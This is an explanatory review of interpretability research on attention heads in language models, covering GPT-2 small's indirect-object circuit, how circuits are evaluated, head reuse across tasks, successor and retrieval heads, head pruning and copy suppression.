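In BABA prompts, the answer is the name after "and". Four heads write a feature at that name, automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to the answer. In ABBA prompts, the answer is the first of the pair, so more general cues about repeated structure replace this match. The labels are tentative because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their label fits, but the division into two groups does not depend on them.

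If Franco and colleagues are right about BABA prompts, the term "S-inhibition" describes only half of what head 8.6 does on them. A head's attention weights sum to one, so increasing head 9.9's attention to the answer has much the same effect as reducing its attention to the repeated name.

### Copying the remaining name

When Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching the name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. On average, 0.59 of these heads' attention from the final "to" goes to "Mary".

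Wang and colleagues ran two further checks of whether the name mover heads copy what they attend to. Over 500 prompts, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The second check tested copying separately from attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP layer and applied the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that position. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. A head's copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples that passed this test. All three name movers score above 95%, and an average head scores below 20%.

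This is the best supported part of the circuit. The name movers copy names in general, and the signals that reach their queries determine which name they copy. The S-inhibition experiments could therefore make them output "John" without altering the heads themselves.

Wang and colleagues left a large gap by not analysing the MLP layers, all of which stay active when the circuit runs. Removing the first MLP layer alone reverses the model's preference. Removing any other single layer has little effect, but removing all the later layers together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task alone, and the circuit diagram does not show what the MLP layers contribute.

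### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for evaluating the circuit as a whole. F(C) is the average logit difference when the circuit C runs and every head outside it is mean-ablated, and F(M) is the same average for the whole model.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. F(C) is 0.46, or 13%, below the full model's 3.56, hence the often-quoted claim that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

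A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model also react alike to damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K means the circuit without the heads in K. In the example, let K be the one sub-circuit that the researcher found. Removing it leaves the circuit empty, while the model still works.

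Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and then whole classes of head, and the gap was small each time. They also built K greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap large, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). One of these sets consisted of two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous-token head (2.2). The large gaps show that the circuit is incomplete, but most of the sets mixed classes in this way, so they give little idea of what is missing.

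Minimality requires every head to earn its place. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

should be large. Take the previous-token heads. With 2.2 already gone, the circuit's logit difference is 2.28, and removing 4.11 too brings it down to 1.31. Every head passes, but Wang and colleagues count a change of 1% of the original logit difference as enough. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 the change is only from 0.45 to 0.41.

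Faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out all the negative name movers, backup heads and heads with less clear roles. It differed from the model by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But it failed the easier completeness tests, because removing some heads hurt its performance much more than the model's. The two circuits did about equally badly on the greedy search.

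*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns similar requirements into statistical tests. One checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other. Another removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is still related to the model's. The two should be unrelated if the circuit is solely responsible for the task. A minimality test checks for connections whose removal makes no significant difference.

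### How far the 87% depends on the method

The headline score depends on how the test is run. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats the measurement with small changes. Replacing ablated outputs with outputs from another prompt instead of the mean lowers the score, and so does ablating at every token position rather than sparing the positions specified in the circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raises it. The version that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it, with specific connections at specific positions, gives a median score well above 100%, meaning the ablated model favours the right name more strongly than the intact model does.

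The circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score. Scores on single prompts vary widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference, which is the divisor, is close to zero on those prompts. The circuit also scores higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA ones, which fits the later finding that the model uses different signals for the two orders.

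Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a similar dependence on the replacement value. On their scale, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit, the 26 heads score 0.96 with mean ablation but 0.64 with resample ablation.

Variengien, one of the researchers who found the circuit, later got even lower figures with a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces everything an explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, path by path. When the paths between the circuit's heads could run through any MLP layer, the model kept 50% of its logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. When the heads could connect only directly, it kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points. Variengien still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour,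 but concluded that many other paths matter too.

Averages over prompts can also hide individual cases where the circuit matches the model poorly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most, and finds very different outputs even on sentences from the original task. Some of the worst cases for IOI have a romantic context. The published procedure doesn't refer to context, so it doesn't obviously explain these cases.

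### When both names occur twice

If the three-step procedure discards every repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should leave it with no answer. This prediction is easy to test.

Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Adding a sentence about "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4% and slightly raised the logit difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The researchers found this weakness by using what they knew about duplicate detection, though they admit that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

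The same result counts against a literal reading of the procedure. GPT-2 small still answered correctly on more than three quarters of the prompts for which the procedure gives no answer. Its confidence in the right answer is sometimes high, for example about 89% when "Mary was happy" is added to the usual sentence about the store.

The effect almost disappears when the extra "Mary" is part of a place name. When John and Mary go to "Mary Park" rather than a place such as "Cedar Park", the logit difference falls by 0.23 on average over 128 matched pairs of prompts, and accuracy falls from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads still respond to the extra "Mary", giving the earlier one an average attention of about 0.53 to 0.57, roughly what they give a repeated subject. But the S-inhibition heads mostly keep attending to the second "John", and the name movers to the original "Mary". Two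 of the S-inhibition heads shift a noticeable amount of attention to the extra name, while a third shifts none.

So the heads seem to keep their roles on these prompts, and the summary is wrong. The model mainly discards the name that the S-inhibition heads read from, which is usually the subject of the last clause, rather than every name that the duplicate-token heads mark. This could also explain the higher error rate with "Mary had a good day", where "Mary" is the subject of a clause too. On those prompts, Wang and colleagues saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the extra "Mary" as well as to the second "John".

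The explanation needs more testing. The evidence from the place names is limited to attention patterns, and no ablation or patching shows that those heads produce the right answer. The explanation also depends on the S-inhibition heads preferring the second "John", but doesn't explain why they do. Wang and colleagues listed these heads' attention patterns among the things they did not understand.

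### The prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong

GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on ordinary IOI prompts, and the procedure cannot explain these either, because it gives the correct answer on every one. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* covers all of the roughly 9 million BABA prompts that the original templates and word lists can produce, and finds that the model prefers the wrong name on 1.348% of them. It also finds that the errors cluster on particular pairs of names, although the procedure treats all names as interchangeable. For instance, the model often fails when "Lisa" is the repeated name and "Katie" is the answer.

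Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as GPT-2 small. With mean ablation, the circuit agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the circuit gives the right name on the other 85% of the model's errors, so it agrees with the correct answer more often than with the model.

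They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Adding randomly chosen heads in a matching pattern reproduced at most 41% of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name, by an amount that lost the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20%. The added heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

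Zhang and colleagues traced 137 newly reproduced errors and found that most involved signals passing through heads Wang and colleagues had already identified. Patching only the changed output of the S-inhibition heads into the queries of the name movers, including the negative and backup heads, made the original circuit choose the wrong name in 120 cases.

Part of the change comes from which object is given. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would read if the object were "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So a word like "bone" can weaken the inhibition of the wrong name, although Zhang and colleagues could not tell which aspect of its meaning is responsible.

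The other route is through the model's representation of the correct name, which five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) change before any name mover reads it. Patching the resulting keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the name movers' queries because they thought the keys of a name so early in the sentence were unlikely to contain much information about the task. That assumption was reasonable for the average prompt, but it left out part of what makes some names harder to retrieve than others.

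## The same kinds of head in other tasks and larger models

The name movers in GPT-2 small copy whichever name other heads direct them to. This mechanism isn't specific to indirect objects, so a model could use the same heads whenever it has to pick one item out of several in the text. Such reuse matters because, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, if a model handled every task with a separate circuit, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

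### Naming the colour of an object

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with the Colored Objects task. The prompt lists three objects, for example a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. A worked example with other objects comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 small does badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first retraced the IOI circuit in the larger model and found all the classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described.

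On 1,000 Colored Objects prompts, GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three listed colours, but the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its circuit for this task works much like the one for IOI. Duplicate-token and induction heads connect the object in the question with its earlier mention. Content gatherer heads, which act at the final token, read the object's name from the question and pass information about it to the queries of the mover heads. The mover heads then attend to the listed colours and copy one of them. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give.

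Taking the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching gives 32 heads that matter for IOI, Colored Objects or both. Of these, 25 (78%) matter for both tasks. Three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover head matter only for IOI, and three content gatherers matter only for Colored Objects.

Not every pair of tasks overlaps this much. GPT-2 medium uses 18 main components to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Three of them also appear in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. The model uses 16 components to name a country's capital, of which four appear in both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, and all four are mover heads. These overlaps are not strictly comparable with the 78%, because these circuits include MLP layers and each overlap is a share of one circuit rather than of two combined. But the difference is large enough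 that two arbitrary tasks probably would not overlap by as much as 78%.

Even so, overlap is limited evidence, because it depends on the cut-off and a head can rank highly on two tasks while doing different things in each. Merullo and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on the four heads that matter only for IOI. On Colored Objects, the three S-inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, which doesn't help the model choose. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is idle. The researchers forced all four heads to split their attention from the final token equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the S-inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed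 only the negative mover head.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. If a head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, making it attend to the two wrong colours will almost certainly help. The mover heads' response is more informative. If the S-inhibition heads can steer the mover heads here as they do in IOI, the intervention should make the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours did fall, by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct effect on the right answer roughly tripled. Across the model, heads with larger effects on the answer before the intervention also tended to gain more from it (a rank correlation of 0.69).

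A list of shared heads would not have been enough to predict this, because the same heads could connect in many different ways. The intervention tests a particular connection on a different kind of text from the one used to find it. It doesn't show that GPT-2 medium uses this connection for colours without the intervention, and the low accuracy suggests that it mostly fails to. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the S-inhibition heads to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

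The overlap shrinks in larger models. The two tasks share five of their ten heads with the most effect on the logits in GPT-2 large, and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL act as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover head on both. A larger model seems to have more heads that can do the same job, so it can use the same method for two tasks without using the same heads.

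### Acronyms in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found an eight-head circuit for turning phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper" into acronyms ("WVZ"). They built 800 such phrases from random nouns so that the model could not have memorised the answers. When they mean-ablated all the other heads, the model's preference for the right letter rose slightly from its original logit difference of 2.22.

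Four of the eight heads are "letter mover" heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4), which attend to the initial of the next word and copy it. The other four pass along information about the previous word. Five of the eight also belong to the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues: name mover 9.9, backup name mover 10.10, induction head 5.8, and previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. Eight heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would include one or two from that circuit on average. The shared heads also do similar jobs in both tasks. Head 9.9 copies a name in the IOI task and a letter in this one, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token in both.

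The copying also depends on position in both tasks, although the acronym heads get positional information from an unusual source: how strongly heads attend to the first token of the text. This attention tends to weaken with distance from the first token, so it can indicate how far along a word is. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the amounts of this attention, along with the position embeddings, between the first and third words. Head 8.11 then attended to the third initial when the model was about to write the first letter. Swapping the position embeddings alone had almost no effect.

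This is evidence that GPT-2 small uses some heads for copying in general. It is weaker than the evidence from Colored Objects because no experiment tested whether the heads interact in the acronym task as they do in IOI.

### Multiple-choice answers in a model with 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, with the letter A, B, C or D. Smaller models in the same family cannot do this. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though it did somewhat better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time.

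The researchers studied how Chinchilla gets from knowing the right answer to naming its letter, leaving aside how it knows the answer. They ranked every component by its direct effect on the right letter relative to the other three. Together, 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. To check this, they copied the outputs of all 45 components from one question into a run on another. The model then mostly gave the first question's answer, recovering most of its usual accuracy.

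The most important of these heads are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final token to the label of the right answer and copy that letter. Earlier heads, mainly head 18 in layer 24, read the text of the right answer and influence the correct letter heads' queries. Merullo and colleagues took the term "content gatherer" from these earlier heads. So a model with 70 billion parameters still has late heads that copy and earlier heads that determine what they copy.

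To examine what the correct letter heads' queries and keys contain, Lieberum and colleagues compressed both to three dimensions, which did not make the heads worse at MMLU questions. Three dimensions are enough to separate four labels, which sat roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers then tested whether the dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list", in which case the compressed heads should work just as well when the labels are random letters, such as O, E, B and P. With random letters, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, they seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla also did the task badly in that format.

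The label "correct letter head" is therefore accurate for ordinary multiple-choice questions but only partly accurate for slightly different ones. The account of the circuit is also incomplete. Most of the 13 MLP layers strongly favour one or two particular letters, and the researchers did not look at their individual neurons. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, though they mention that later components might be recalibrating the model's confidence.

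### Successor heads and retrieval heads

Instead of tracing a circuit for one task, researchers can define a role by a test and look for heads that pass it in many models, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" or "12" into "13". For each token t in eight such sequences, they computed

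W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E t)

Here W_E gives the token's starting vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Like the copy score for name movers, the formula shows what the head would write if it attended only to t. A head succeeds on t if the next item in the sequence gets a higher logit than every other item, and a successor head is one that succeeds on more than half the tokens.

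Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, but no head in GPT-2 large passed their test. In Pythia-1.4B the role is concentrated in head 0 of layer 12, whose score is eight times the next highest.

The successor head seems to rely on a representation of numbers shared by different sequences. In Pythia-1.4B, a direction that stands for "ends in 5" appears in the first MLP layer's output for "5", "25" and "fifth". Replacing that direction with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth" made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was higher, such replacements worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was lower, because the head favours larger numbers. They did not work for days or letters of the alphabet.

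The score comes from the weights alone, so a head could score well even if the model never used it. Gould and colleagues therefore collected 64 passages from real documents in which the next token continued a numbered list. In all 64, removing the successor head's direct effect lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's direct effect.

Retrieval heads find a piece of information somewhere in a long text and copy it into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for them by hiding a sentence, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text and asking a question about it. A head counts as copying a token when the model writes a token of the hidden sentence while the head attends most to that same token in the text. Its retrieval score is the share of the sentence's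 tokens that it copies, averaged over about 600 trials. An ordinary induction head could also score well once the model has begun repeating the sentence, so the score does not cleanly separate the two roles.

In Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen models, about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads (about 5% of the total) brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50, while disabling random heads did much less damage. A model that lost a few of its strongest retrieval heads might mention the sandwich but leave out the park, and after losing more it made up an answer. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, disabling retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning and question answering about recent news articles, but made little difference to multiple-choice questions that the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

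Wu and colleagues also compared models with versions that had been trained further, for example to follow instructions or handle longer texts. The heads' scores correlated above 0.8, so further training mostly left the role with the same heads. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, but this is no evidence against the role being general, because head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another. Researchers still use the score. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), for instance, starts from it to try to improve how models handle long texts.

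### Heads that change jobs during training

Most circuit studies examine a finished model, so they don't show whether a head keeps the same function as training continues. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed IOI and three other simple tasks through 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model. They traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using a fast approximation to patching that estimates the importance of every connection at once. They then scored the heads in each circuit with the usual tests for induction heads, successor heads, name movers and copy suppression heads.

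Each role appeared at a similar point in training regardless of model size. Name movers, for example, emerged after roughly 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, at about the time the models learned IOI or just before.

But individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout. Tigges and colleagues suspect that self-repair helps to keep performance stable, but did not test this.

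To find out whether the method also changed, they measured how much each step of the IOI procedure depended on the expected kind of head. For example, for the step from S-inhibition heads to name movers, they divided the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the name movers. At each checkpoint, they counted the heads that passed the test for the role at that point, so a change of heads would not by itself lower the ratio. The ratios stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

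The steps differed slightly across sizes. Pythia-160M's IOI circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks.

This supports the idea that a model can keep using the same method after different heads take over carrying it out, at least for IOI. But a figure just above 50% still leaves much of a step to other heads. All the models come from one family and learned from the same data, and the tasks are easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may well give different results.

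### Recurring roles in newer open models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses short logic problems, such as whether "not A or not B" holds when A is true and B is false. It identifies the same three head roles in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in both of the prompt orders tested. The Qwen3 models depend more on the tokens that state the facts, while Llama depends more on the expression to evaluate.

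*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. On average, 73% of the heads it associates with a task were the same in both, and those heads also produced the same outputs. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different sets. A head that appeared in two tasks often produced different outputs in each.

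Comparing lists of heads can also underestimate how much tasks share. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt, which an earlier study had attributed to heads specific to each task. Searches using different relations between words return different sets of heads, but each set contains a general part that transfers to other relations. The relation mainly adjusts that part's effect.

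Some heads specialise in a subject rather than an operation. *Head Pursuit* (2025) scores heads in language models and vision-language models by how well their outputs match a concept such as colours or numbers. Reversing the outputs of the matching heads made the models worse at tasks that need the concept, and strengthening them made the models mention it more.

These results don't establish how often reuse happens, because researchers tend to compare tasks they already expect to be similar. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from a short review that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting. One of the studies it reviews found that, on variants of the IOI prompt, the model reuses the original circuit but adds connections.

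### One head with several jobs, and one job for several heads

A test for a particular role cannot show what else a head does. Gould and colleagues examined the successor head of Pythia-1.4B, which easily passes the test for its role, on 128 random passages from the model's training data. They replaced the head's direct effect with its direct effect on other text, and recorded where the model's predictions got worse. Cases that needed the next item in a sequence accounted for only 33% of the damage. Acronyms accounted for 11%, copying an earlier token for 11%, and choosing a later but not adjacent item for 10%. About a third of the damage fitted none of these descriptions.

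Kissane and colleagues met a related problem when they described all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they looked for what the ten learned features most closely tied to it had in common. They warn that a head with several jobs may seem to have only one if that job dominates those ten features. Their method also misses jobs that need several heads at once.

If a letter mover in the acronym circuit copies letters, its OV matrix should map each capital at the start of a word to the same capital in the acronym. This pattern is faint for head 8.11 alone, and becomes clear only when García-Carrasco and colleagues add the matrices of all four letter movers. In Chinchilla, some heads attend mainly to one fixed letter, whatever the right answer is. Lieberum and colleagues note that most of these heads could not pick the right answer individually, but a group of them might.

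### How many heads a model needs

Two studies from 2019 raised the question of whether most heads do anything important. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in an English-to-French translation model and in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The translation model's encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing them one at a time changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount in only eight cases, and in four of those the quality improved.

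The other 88 heads are not all useless. When Michel and colleagues removed heads together, starting with those that seemed least important, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. So a head can be dispensable while the others are present and still matter once they are gone, which is also what one would expect of backup heads.

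In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model a gate that could close, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. This removed 38 of the 48 heads but lowered the model's BLEU score by only 0.15. BLEU is a standard measure of translation quality, and scores are usually a few tens of points. A similar model for film subtitles lost all but four heads, and its score fell by 0.25.

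The heads removed last had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or the rarest words in the sentence, or linking a verb to its subject or object. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had every kind the researchers had identified.

The further training let the remaining encoder heads adapt to the loss of the others, so Voita and colleagues' experiment shows how few heads the task requires, which may be many fewer than the original model used. They kept the other half of the model fixed so that the removed heads' jobs could not move there. Michel and colleagues did no retraining, so their results are better evidence of what the original model relied on. Neither study used a model like GPT-2, which only predicts the next token.

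Theoretical work offers a reason for surplus heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) considers a simplified setting in which the data contain F hidden features and the model has H heads. About H − F heads can be removed with little loss, leaving roughly one per feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that splitting a fixed number of dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations a model has to track, until each head has too few dimensions to work well. Both papers predict that a model will have specialised heads as well as heads it can spare, but the number of features in real text is unknown, so it can't be compared with the number of heads.

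### Features instead of heads

If one head can do several jobs and several heads can share a job, the head may be the wrong unit of analysis. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, and different tasks may use different ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that two tasks which rely on different features in the same head or MLP layer will seem to share that component. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for six tasks had 17 components in common, of which 14 were whole MLP layers and three were attention heads. Because an MLP layer has thousands of neurons, sharing one is weak evidence that two tasks use the same computation.

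This is why the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025 use learned features as nodes. To build one, researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP layers in which only a few of a very large number of features are active at a time. Ideally each feature has a single meaning, such as "the name of a city". The researchers then run a prompt, keep the original model's attention patterns, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Heads are part of the connections rather than nodes, because they carry a feature's effect from one token to another, and a single connection can combine the effects of many heads.

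It isn't clear yet whether smaller units solve the problem of overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds that neuron circuits are much more specific to one task than circuits of whole components, but that few of the neurons recur from one example of the task to the next. A good unit would be both specific to the task and consistent across its examples. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This finding is preliminary and does not cover the replacement layers that attribution graphs use.

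Head labels also describe how some heads affect where others attend. The original attribution graphs leave this out because they keep the attention patterns fixed. For IOI, such a graph could show that information about "Mary" reaches the output, but not how the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend to "Mary". Explaining that requires looking at the name movers' queries and keys, whether one describes their contents as the outputs of particular heads or as features.

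## Heads that suppress the likely answer

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the correct name, "Mary", but lower its logit. The effect is too small to stop the model from usually predicting "Mary". Their behaviour is puzzling because training adjusts every head to improve the model's predictions.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, resolved most of the puzzle by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They found that the head mostly lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text, and that this behaviour is not specific to IOI. Such repetitions are often mistakes, but in IOI the repeated word is the correct answer.

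### Copy suppression in three steps

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Copy suppression helps as follows:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that already appears in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Because probabilities add up to one, "war" becomes more likely even if its own logit stays the same. In another example, the model favoured a second "Adobe" in a sentence about users who chose easy-to-guess Adobe passwords.

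To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues examined the 5% of predictions that head 10.7 affected most, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, a word from the text met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, it was one of the two words the head attended to most, and its logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

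### Evidence from the weights

A sample of text can only show what the head does with the words in it. The weights make it possible to check nearly every token in the vocabulary, using two large matrices. The first describes what the head writes:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

This is the product that Gould and colleagues used to find successor heads. Column t contains the logits the head would add if it attended only to token t, and the diagonal entry is the amount it would add to the logit of t itself. For 84.7% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative of the roughly 50,000 in its column. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance gives little reason to expect them next.

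The pattern also holds on real text. In 78% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The most suppressed token was often a closely related word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", so the head seems to suppress a small group of related words.

The second matrix describes where the head attends:

W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

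Row t gives the attention score of every possible earlier token when the query is the unembedding vector of t, as if the residual stream contained only a prediction of t. The diagonal entry is the largest in 95.7% of rows, so a prediction of "love", for example, attracts attention to earlier instances of "love".

The head responds more to the token the model predicts than to the current token. McDougall and colleagues tested this because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might have been matching similar vectors, as a duplicate-token head does. When they replaced the query with the first MLP layer's output for t, which represents t as the current token rather than the predicted one, the match became much weaker.

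### How much of the head this explains

These tests show that the head can suppress copying, but not how much else it does. To find out, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained.

The researchers kept the vectors that the head copies from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with their averages. Of each vector they kept, they used only the part along that token's unembedding direction, and only if it lowered the token's logit. The head can then do little except suppress predicted words that already appear in the text.

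They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Let D_CS be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_MA the divergence when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect. The share explained is

1 − D_CS / D_MA

and it came to 76.9%. For the 1% of predictions on which removing the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

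Part of the remainder is probably still copy suppression. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from the restriction on writing. That restriction keeps the direction for "prisons" but discards any separate suppression of "prison", which would account for some of the loss.

However, the same procedure preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, which makes the 76.9% figure less remarkable. The result also depends on the measure. When the researchers used the model's loss instead of the KL divergence, the reduced head reproduced 82% of the average change but only 45% of the change on individual predictions when the sign was ignored. Head 10.7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and these opposite changes cancel in the average.

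The 76.9% test kept the head's original attention weights for the tokens that passed the filter. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention from the unembedding direction of each earlier token alone, and recovered only 25% of the effect. Including related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for each token, raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. This suggests that the test was missing the suppression of names, rather than that the head has a very different job.

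### Why lowering a good guess can help

Suppose the model gives a token probability p, but the token turns out to be right with frequency q in such contexts. If a head lowers its logit by s, the average loss changes by

q·s + log(1 − p + p·e⁻ˢ)

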